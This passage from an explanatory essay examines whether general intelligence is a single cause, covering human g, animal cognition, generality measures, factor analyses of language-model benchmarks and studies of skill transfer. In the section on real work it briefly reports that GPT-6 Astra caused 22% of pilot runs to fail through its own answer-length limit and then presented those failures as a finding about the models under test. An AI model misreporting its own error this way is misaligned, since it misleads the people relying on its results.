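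Bonds are one possible explanation for the positive correlations. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose another, *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another to grow during development. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. The theory's equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from each other's presence.

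A case with two abilities shows how this creates a correlation. Each ability has its own limit, set by genes and surroundings, and the two limits are unrelated. Each ability settles at its own limit plus a quarter of the other ability's final level. Anyone with a high limit for one ability therefore ends up somewhat better at both, and across a population the two abilities correlate at 0.47. Mutualism, unlike a fixed g, also predicts that people who are better at one ability will gain more in the other. In one group of people tested repeatedly, those with higher vocabulary scores gained more at matrix reasoning (finding the missing piece in a pattern), and vice versa.

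Kovacs and Conway (2019) offer another explanation, *process overlap*. Each test uses several mental processes, and some of these, such as controlling attention, are used in many different tests. Someone who loses track of a long question may get it wrong whether it is about words or shapes. On this account, an IQ score is an index of specific abilities and doesn't measure an underlying general one. Thomson had likewise compared factors to a cost-of-living index, which is useful even though no single thing in the shops makes all prices rise.

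### The case for g as a cause

Those who think g is a real cause have several replies. Tredoux argues that Thomson merely divided general ability into parts. He says the correlations appear only because the bonds can raise scores on any kind of test, and that most people would call a store of such bonds general intelligence. Thomson had heard this objection and thought it missed his point, which was that the causes behind the factors formed "an inextricable tangle".

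Tredoux also doubts that the model could describe real thinking. Bonds contribute independently, so a person with twice as many should score twice as much, but a hard problem often has steps that depend on earlier steps. Adding helpers who all work on the first step won't solve it. He thinks the model also fails to explain the main puzzle of why tests as different as vocabulary and visual patterns both have high loadings. Two prominent defenders of g had criticised the bonds theory earlier. Hans Eysenck thought data on reaction times made it unlikely, and Arthur Jensen thought it too vague to refute directly.

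Defenders of g also cite two facts that do not show it is a single cause: it predicts school results, job performance, income and even longevity, and it is partly heritable. Shalizi observes that height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, but meaningless. Similarly, a score that combined IQ with physical fitness might predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would consider it a single trait.

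Correlations can't settle the argument between the bonds model and the g model. *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) calls them "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain very differently. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page from Shalizi's notebooks, suggests plotting people's scores on three tests in three dimensions, after averaging each person's scores over many repetitions to remove random error. If a single factor plus random error produced the scores, the points would lie along a straight line. If thousands of bonds produced them, the points would spread out in all directions. But g combined with lasting abilities specific to each test would also spread them out, so this check would rule out only the simplest form of the g model.

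If two models predict the same correlations, they shorten a description by the same number of bits, whichever is right. The cause of the correlations matters when something changes one ability. Improving one bond would raise a test score slightly, while under mutualism improving one ability could improve others over time. This is one reason researchers are interested in training studies.

### General factors in animals

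Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in non-human animals. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). With a correlation of that size, performance on one task predicts about 3% of the variance in another, and an animal that is above average at one has about a 56% chance of being above average at the other. They describe this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

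Other reports seem much more favourable to a general factor. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance in mice tested on five learning tasks. *A Modular Mind?* gives 23–44% for mice. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022) gives 30–60% across several species, compared with about 40% for people.

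Much of the disagreement disappears once we account for the number of tasks. Researchers often use a *principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. With five tasks, this sum captures at least a fifth of the variance even when the tasks are unrelated. If all five correlate at 0.185, it captures 35%. If the figures of 38–43% for mice are also shares of variance captured by a principal component, they correspond to average correlations of only about 0.23 to 0.29. In a battery of eleven tests, capturing 40% would take an average correlation of 0.34. The same percentage therefore reflects weaker correlations in a short battery than in a long one, so the figures of about 40% for mice and people are less alike than they appear.

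The average of 0.185 may be too low. Measurement errors reduce correlations, as Spearman knew, and birds are hard to measure consistently. Song sparrows showed two factors instead of one, and Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that this may be because the birds performed unreliably from year to year.

The choice of tasks can also raise the figure. If every task in a battery rewards an animal for linking a signal with food, a strong common factor may reflect only that kind of learning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) mentions a proposal that such learning affects animals' results more than people's, and that people are more likely to look for rules. If so, the same factor could have different causes in different species.

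In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) consider the findings in rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but want independent checks before anyone treats an animal's g as intelligence. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) identified a common factor above several narrower abilities in dogs. It regarded this factor as only a statistical construct without such checks, so it looked for links between the factor and the dogs' interest in exploring and in new things.

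### Differences between pigeons

Even a strong general factor only describes differences within a population. Suppose a biologist measures the speed, turning circle and endurance of a thousand pigeons and finds that one factor accounts for half the variance. The factor would help predict which pigeons turn sharply, but it wouldn't explain how pigeons stay in the air. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane would need to know which features pigeons share that cats lack.

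Correlations leave out whatever all members of a population share. Doubling every pigeon's speed or adding twenty marks to every boy's French score wouldn't change any correlation. An ability that everyone has to the same degree has no variance, so it can't contribute to g. Nearly all adults can recognise a cup, follow a simple conversation and find their way around their own home. Test designers leave out such tasks because they don't help to tell people apart. But these tasks would fill much of an ordinary person's capability profile, and a listener can predict that the person can do them without knowing the person's g.

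A million copies of one program have no general factor, however many goals they achieve, because they differ only by chance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that anyone can distort the factor by adding many copies of a program that is good at only a few hard problems, until the other programs become outliers. The results of factor analyses of language models therefore depend on which models the researcher includes.

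We can still count g as modest evidence for core skills, since tests with nothing in common would have no obvious reason to correlate. But g does not measure how general any one individual is, and a population with a strong g may include a few extreme specialists.

### Capability and generality in one individual

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed their measures of capability and generality to work for a single individual. They start by giving each goal a difficulty, h, and plotting the individual's success rate at that difficulty, ψ(h). *Capability* is the area under this curve:

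Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Someone who always succeeds up to a difficulty of 5 and always fails beyond it has a capability of 5. *Spread* measures how far the curve departs from such a sharp drop:

S = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

*Generality* is 1/S. To make scores comparable between tests, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

Imagine three agents that face equal numbers of goals at every difficulty from 0 to 10. All three succeed at half of the goals.

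| Pattern of success | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up to 5, never above | 5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Half the time at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Never up to 5, always above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

An agent with infinite generality succeeds at every task below a certain difficulty and fails at every task above it. Spread measures how gradual the change from success to failure is. If the rate at which success declines with difficulty follows a bell curve, the spread equals that curve's standard deviation.

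The new measure distinguishes the two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One has steadier task scores (a variance of 0.016, against 0.203) but is erratic at every level of difficulty. The other is reliable on easy items, and its performance drops sharply as items get harder, so it is more general by this measure.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from people, animals and machines. These are some of the averages:

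| Test | Subjects | Source of the difficulty | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes through mazes | 496 people | features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Continuing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | complexity of the series | 0.41 |
| Recognising distorted pictures | people, macaques, neural networks | amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | number of smells | 0.28 |
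| Physical puzzles | 53 orangutans | the group's own scores | 0.74 |
| Primate test battery | people, chimpanzees, orangutans | scores of a reference group | 0.91 |
| Video games | AI systems, one human reference | comparison with the human | 0.88 |

The maze results show how far generality can differ from g. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals came close to solving every maze below a certain difficulty and failing every maze above it. About 13% of the people had negative generality, meaning that they did relatively worse on the easy mazes. They may have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as always staying near the middle.

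The difficulty of each letter series was measured with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for computing time. Two programs designed for series that move through the alphabet in regular steps scored highly on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of that kind but failed simple ones with other patterns.

People were both the most capable and the most general group at recognising pictures. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, but none of the six neural networks did. But in a simple test of learning from rewards, a basic learning algorithm was more general than people of similar capability. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. Their comparison can't be extended to current models.

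They also looked for Spearman's suggested pattern, in which g is weaker among more able people. If the same were true of individuals, generality should fall as capability rises. In most of the tests, generality and capability were unrelated or rose together. The correlation was strongest in the picture test, at 0.92, but that test covered a small range of difficulties, and its design may have produced the correlation.

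### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The last three rows of the table have high values partly because their difficulties are derived from scores. For the orangutans, these are the same scores that the measure then summarises. The first four rows are a stricter check because their difficulties are based on properties of the tasks.

Low generality may reflect a poor measure of difficulty. The rats' success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember. This could mean that their memory is erratic, or that the number of smells is not what makes the task hard for them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which performance collapses.

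An experiment with 419 programs for classifying iris flowers used two measures of difficulty. Under the first, a flower is hard if most of the flowers that resemble it belong to other species. Under the second, difficulty is the number of questions a decision tree needs to identify the flower. Average generality was 0.75 with the first measure and 0.84 with the second, and the most general program was different. The correlation between generality and capability changed sign, from −0.32 to 0.11.

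The numbers used for difficulty can also affect which agent counts as more general, even when the order of the goals stays the same. Suppose that one agent always succeeds below a difficulty of 1, always fails above 3, and succeeds half the time in between. A second agent's uncertain range is 8 to 9. Their spreads are 1 and 0.5, so the second agent is more general. If another researcher squares all the difficulty numbers, the goals stay in the same order, but the uncertain ranges become 1 to 9 and 64 to 81. The spreads become 4 and 8.5, so the first agent is now more general. The number of bits needed to describe each agent's results on a fixed list of goals doesn't change, because a threshold code uses only the order of the goals.

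Low generality also doesn't imply a long description. If chess goals make up the same proportion of a list at every level of difficulty, a program that wins only at chess has the same success rate at every level. Its rescaled generality is 0, the same as for an agent whose successes are random. But "wins at chess and fails at everything else" describes the chess program completely, while describing the random agent requires a full list of its successes. The measure detects short descriptions based on a common threshold of difficulty, but not those based on domains.

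Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want researchers to judge language models by generality instead of intelligence. They argue that one can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming that a hidden trait explains its results. Their formula for spread differs from the 2021 definition they cite. It adds up the squared distances of an agent's successes from their average difficulty, so even an agent with a perfectly sharp threshold has some spread. An agent that passes everything up to a difficulty of 3 gets a generality of 0.67, and one that passes everything up to 6 gets 0.24, although the second can do everything the first can. Under the 2021 definition, both have a spread of zero.

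## How many dimensions describe language models' abilities

Researchers can give a language model far more tests than they can give a person, and many of the scores are public, so they can look for general factors in much larger tables of scores than Spearman had. Each row is a model, each column is a *benchmark* (a standard set of questions or tasks), and each cell is a score. The table has a low dimension if a few numbers for each model and a few for each benchmark are enough to reproduce most of it.

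### From a table to a number of factors

Most studies extend Spearman's model to several abilities:

score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + … + a part specific to the benchmark

A benchmark's loadings are the same for all models, and a model's abilities are the same for all benchmarks. Researchers rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, calculate the correlations between benchmarks, and look for the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variance. They then have to decide how many to keep.

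Chance correlations between benchmarks make that decision harder. In a table of random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks, each benchmark supplies 2.3% of the variance, but the largest principal component captures about 7%. *Parallel analysis* allows for this by generating random tables of the same shape and keeping only components that are larger than their counterparts in those tables. Kaiser's rule, an older method, keeps every component that captures more variance than one benchmark supplies, so it would keep more than a dozen components from the random table.

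In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three colleagues applied factor analysis to 29 language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac emphasised a single dominant factor. There is still no agreed number, even after newer and larger studies.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed published scores for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 4,395 open models and nineteen parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks, ranging from judging film reviews to answering medical exam questions.

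| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors | Variance explained | Scores in the table | Numbers in the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% | 1,560 | 166 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | first factor: 72% of what the five explain | 83,505 | 22,070 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | at least 85% | 2,640 | 832 |

The last column counts one ability per factor for each model and one loading per factor for each benchmark. It leaves out each benchmark's average and spread, which add little. All three descriptions are much shorter than the tables they summarise, but none reproduces the scores exactly.

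### Why the counts differ

A study can only find abilities that its benchmarks test. In the 156-model analysis, every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on the single factor, and Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A more varied set of 44 benchmarks is more likely to reveal separate factors.

The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule together with a threshold of 85% of the variance, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Their factor for social and ethical judgement is weak. Its highest loading is 0.38, so it accounts for only about 14% of the variance even in the benchmark most closely tied to it. But all eight factors reappeared when they removed 30% of the models at random, which would be surprising if the factors were mostly noise.

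These factors group benchmarks differently from the usual domains. Two benchmarks that test whether one sentence supports another fall under different factors, and a summarisation benchmark shares a factor with a maths benchmark. Maimon and colleagues call this shared factor precision and fidelity. They had language models propose the factors' names from descriptions of the benchmarks with the highest loadings, so the names are interpretations.

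Even a single table of scores can support two answers. In Kearns's data, one principal component captured at least 73% of the variance in the raw scores whichever part of the collection he left out, but parallel analysis indicated five factors. The relative sizes of the factors also depended on how the scores were scaled. With raw scores, the two largest factors accounted for 72% and 16% of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns stretched the scale near the top and bottom, so that going from 98% to 99% counted for more than going from 50% to 51%, the three largest accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

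Kearns argues that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size, and that his method removes it by including size explicitly. But the more even split also appeared when he stretched the scale and left size out, so stretching the scale seems to account for most of the change.

A factor that explains 75% of the variance also shortens a description only modestly, because it halves the typical error. Suppose that scores on ten benchmarks follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that all ten load equally on the factor. Stating one model's scores to the nearest point takes about 64 bits without the factor and 56 with it. Stating them to the nearest ten points takes about 30 bits without it and 23 with it. The factor conveys a model's general level well, but a description must still include most of the detail.

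### Epoch AI's index and a second dimension

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which describes a model's abilities with a single number. The index combines scores from many benchmarks, and an S-shaped curve for each benchmark converts a model's index into its expected score on that benchmark. The index can therefore place models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

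Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a search for further dimensions in the data behind the index, which then covered thirty-nine benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. The second was only borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights on understanding video and solving very hard maths problems. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

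Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so the analysts filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the table look simpler than a complete one would, because it copies patterns from the known scores into the gaps. Some of the later components, which looked like noise, might reflect real differences that the filling-in smoothed away.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. Someone choosing between them for a programming job by overall score would pick the wrong model. Differences of this size hardly matter when comparing models released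 years apart, but they can reverse the order of the leading models.

### Predicting results outside the fit

A better test of a short description is how well it predicts results that weren't used to produce it. Maimon and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and recalculated the factors from the other 43. They then used twelve models' scores on the missing benchmark to estimate its loadings, and predicted the other 48 models' scores. Predicted and actual scores correlated above 0.85 for benchmarks that resembled others in the set, but the predictions were worse for less typical benchmarks.

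They also estimated new models' abilities from twelve benchmarks and used these estimates to reconstruct the scores on all 44. The average squared error for twenty models was 0.095. If this is in standardised units, where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, the eight abilities left about a tenth of the variance unexplained. But when they fitted the factors to 48 older models and applied them to newer ones, the error rose to between 0.32 and 0.42. An error three or four times as large suggests that the space of skills needs regular updating, although Maimon and colleagues still describe the newer models as moving within the same space.

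In a different test, Kearns estimated five abilities from eighteen parts of BIG-Bench Hard, used the lowest 80% of scores on the nineteenth part to learn how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%. His average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when he predicted from model size alone. A rival method that used principal components had an error of 1.47, but the difference from his was not statistically significant. Two parts, a puzzle about people's schedules and another about liars, accounted for nearly half of the total error. The five abilities therefore predicted scores well on most of the puzzles and badly on a few, even though all the puzzles came from one collection.

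Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists give to people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven ordinary benchmarks. If that held more widely, the benchmark average would predict about three-quarters of the variance in the average on the new tests. However, scores on the picture version of the pattern test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Both correlations are imprecise because only ten models were tested.

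*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes on the method behind Epoch AI's index, compares models' capability scores with estimates by the organisation METR of how long a task each model can complete. Capability scores based on many benchmarks predicted these estimates better than scores from a typical single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variance.

People's preferences are harder to summarise. Chatbot Arena rates models by asking people to compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Across thirteen models, these ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average of the eight abilities and at 0.86 with a plain average of the benchmark scores. Dhar and colleagues compared the same kind of ratings with scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers use to test machine intelligence, and found that people often preferred the model that scored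 lower on the puzzles.

A factor model can't predict scores on a new benchmark until some language models have been tested on it. Zhou and colleagues' eighteen scales avoid this problem because a rubric rates the demands of each question in advance. Their method also predicts success on single questions, so its accuracy of about 88% is some of the best evidence that a fairly short description can work, although it uses eighteen numbers per model instead of one or eight.

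### Size, release date and family

A general factor can arise because the models in a table come from different years. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but developers raise both by two standard deviations every year. In a table with equal numbers of models from four consecutive years, the abilities would correlate at 0.83. Epoch AI gives the spread in release dates as one reason benchmarks correlate highly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

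The single number is still informative in this example if the listener doesn't know when the model came out. Once the listener knows the year, the model's result on one ability doesn't help predict its result on the other. In terms of conditional complexity, K(profile | goals) could be much smaller than the length of the plain list, but the general factor would not reduce K(profile | goals, year). A fair test of core skills would therefore compare models from the same period, but there are far fewer models to compare within one period, and their scores are closer together.

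Model size could produce a general factor in the same way. The average correlation across Kearns's nineteen puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that he could predict from the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Size accounted for about 47% of the variance in his dominant factor, so the general factor isn't just size, at least as measured by the number of parameters. That number doesn't reflect how much data a developer used or how good the data was, and both may also raise many scores together.

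Even if model size explained the whole factor, we wouldn't know why. Larger models may have stronger core skills, or they may have room for more separate pieces of knowledge. Thomson's theory of bonds raises the same difficulty in explaining human abilities.

Counting related models as independent can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kearns's 4,395 models had only 64 distinct architectures. If they fell into 64 equal groups, with half of the variance between groups, an average over all of them would be about as precise as an average over 126 independent models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, deal with this by giving each family of models its own hidden abilities, which all its members share. Their proof that the estimates approach the true values requires the number of families to grow, not just the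 number of models in each. In data on hundreds of models, they found that separate patterns for different skills and families fitted better than one overall law.

Similarity between benchmarks only partly explains the general factor. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. One would expect the same-category correlation to be higher, and the small, uneven samples of models may explain why it isn't. But even if the correlation across categories were only 0.68, that would be strong for tests that look unrelated. Epoch's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

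### Training aimed at the tests

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

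In the contingent world, a short description could exist without any core skills. If every developer divides its effort among the same fifty abilities in the same proportions, one number for its total effort predicts all fifty. That number describes the developer's budget, and it would not predict scores on tasks that developers had neglected. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on operating software, and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced maths.

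Researchers could tell the two worlds apart by finding an unusual test and checking whether the general factor predicts models' scores on it. The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted come fairly close to such a test. But outsiders seldom know what a developer used for training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. Some models have also seen benchmark questions and answers during training, which can raise their scores without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

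### Real work

Most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, so they may share a dimension that other work doesn't. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards they would apply to an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the test gave six models eleven tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose overall indices were only about two points apart, both met 65% of the requirements.

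*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, however, none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that led the index. Those two had roughly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. This is a large error for a one-number description. An average over a few tasks is noisy, but with eleven tasks, a 50-point difference on one task moves the average by only 4.5 points, so a 17-point gap would require almost four such differences, all in the same direction.

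The second component favours Claude models at tasks that involve operating software, which might explain some of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the earlier pair tied. The order of the newer pair is reversed on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Describing the leading models' results on real work therefore seems to take at least a few numbers for each model, and perhaps one for each field.

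Hong and colleagues also found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length that left 22% of runs without an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

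A single dimension can account for a gap of this kind if all models share it. Open-ended tasks could rank as harder, and a single threshold could still describe each model. The same applies to the low success rates in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, where Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A description needs another dimension when the ranking of models changes from one kind of task to another, as it did for the two leaders.

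Language models may also need their own difficulty ranking. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the three psychological tests were hard for people with which were hard for each of ten models. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the difficulty rankings matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was close to zero or negative. Even GPT-5 had trouble with one task that people found easy, the search for hidden tokens. It scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information about the boxes.

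## Whether skills transfer and combine

Test scores can correlate because of a core skill, but also because of model size, release date or thousands of overlapping bonds. Researchers can get round this problem by training one ability and measuring whether the others change. If working memory (holding information in mind while using it) helps people to read, calculate and solve puzzles, then improving it should improve all three.

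*Transfer* is improvement at one task caused by learning another. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, between closely related tasks such as algebra and geometry, from *far transfer*, between loosely related tasks such as algebra and Chinese. People who expect a few core skills to suffice need evidence of at least some far transfer, or a good explanation for its absence.

### Training people

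*The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes some of the earliest experiments on whether skills transfer. People practised estimating the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their estimates improved, but less so for other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share identical elements, such as a habit of correcting for guesses that tend to be too low.

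They even doubted that judging areas was a single ability. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but 3.1 for areas of 42. Each figure came from only ten guesses, but in four of the six series they examined, jumps like this were too large or too common to be due to chance. They acknowledged that practice at one task might still have helped people learn another faster, because their experiments measured how well people did after training.

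Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, asked whether chess makes people cleverer or clever people take up chess. They combined experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then tested other skills. These are the average gains over control groups, in standard deviations:

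| Training and outcome | All controls | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, other skills | 0.34 | | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music, other skills | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, other skills | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, other memory tasks | | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A gain of 0.34 would move an average child ahead of about 63% of the control group. But passive control groups get no activity, so the trained children may do better because they expect to, or because they enjoy something new. Active control groups do a different activity, which evens out these effects. Far transfer almost disappeared in comparisons with active control groups, while near transfer hardly changed.

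The figures for working memory are hard to reconcile with it being a trainable core skill. If each standard deviation of working memory added half a standard deviation to other skills, the children's gain of 0.44 standard deviations should have added 0.22. The measured gain in other skills was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.15. Working memory may affect other skills less than that, or the children may have learned tricks for memory tasks, such as grouping items, without improving their working memory itself.

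Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, drew on 332 samples with about 22,000 participants and added video games and exercise games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they used only active control groups and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. With the same restrictions, the near-transfer effect of working-memory training fell from 0.30 to 0.19. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude that far-transfer effects "do not exist".

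The result was exactly zero partly because of the method Sala and colleagues used. When one of their statistical tests found no clear effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. They also counted only results from immediately after the training, so their analysis couldn't detect benefits that took months to appear.

*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports benefits of that kind. The study followed 572 German children aged six and seven. Classes chosen at random spent a lesson a day for five weeks on working-memory exercises, while the other classes had their normal lessons. Shortly after the training, the trained children were better at memory tasks but not at geometry, pattern puzzles or resisting impulses. About a year later, they were ahead in all three by 0.24 to 0.38 standard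 deviations. Three years after the training, they were also 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic type of secondary school, although the researchers knew the type of school for only 393 children.

A delay makes sense if better working memory helps children learn faster, a possibility Thorndike and Woodworth left open. But eight of the ten exercises trained memory for shapes and positions, so geometry and pattern puzzles may be closer to the training than they look. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* also reports better impulse control and uneven gains in mathematics. These results are a good reason to run more trials with long follow-ups, but they are too few to establish far transfer.

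### General abilities that training doesn't change

An ability can be general and still be hard to train. Height helps with both volleyball and changing light bulbs, but playing volleyball doesn't make an adult taller. Gobet and Sala think fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is also hard to train. Sala and colleagues accept that some people excel in several fields, and attribute this to higher cognitive ability, which helps people learn faster in each field.

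A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence may be a "skill acquisition module" that produces specialised skills. This resembles the adaptable agent that builds a special process for each new kind of task. The lack of far transfer isn't evidence against such a learning ability, but it lengthens the record of practice that must accompany it, because practice in one domain can't replace practice in another.

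School lasts much longer than a few weeks of memory exercises. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. The estimate was 1.2 points in studies that adjusted for an earlier test score, and 2.1 in studies of laws that kept children in school longer. It was 5.2 in studies that compared children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, but none of those studies checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

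*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions the lowest figure, which it treats as the effect of higher education. An early test measures ability imprecisely, so teenagers with the same score can differ in true ability. Those with higher ability are more likely to go to university and also tend to score higher later, even if university taught them nothing that IQ tests measure.

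Education improved every broad type of test that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob examined. This could mean that it raises general ability (g), or that schools teach many separate skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these explanations using 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about age 70. Most had also taken an intelligence test at 11. The best-fitting statistical model linked education directly to seven of the ten tests, with no link to g. The other three tests all involved holding a sequence of numbers, letters or positions in mind, an ability that working-memory training tries to improve. Models that included a link to g also fitted well, so this is moderate evidence for separate gains.

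Even arithmetic may not transfer between a market and a classroom. *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,436 children who worked in markets in India. Nearly all of them did complex calculations effectively at work. Schoolchildren were more accurate on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Describing either group as "good at arithmetic" would therefore summarise its abilities poorly.

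### Training language models

Researchers can train copies of the same language model in different ways, which they can't do with people. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave a model called Qwen3-14B-Base extra training on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement: it attempted each problem and received a reward if its final answer was correct. Another learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

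| Test | Before | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Detecting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

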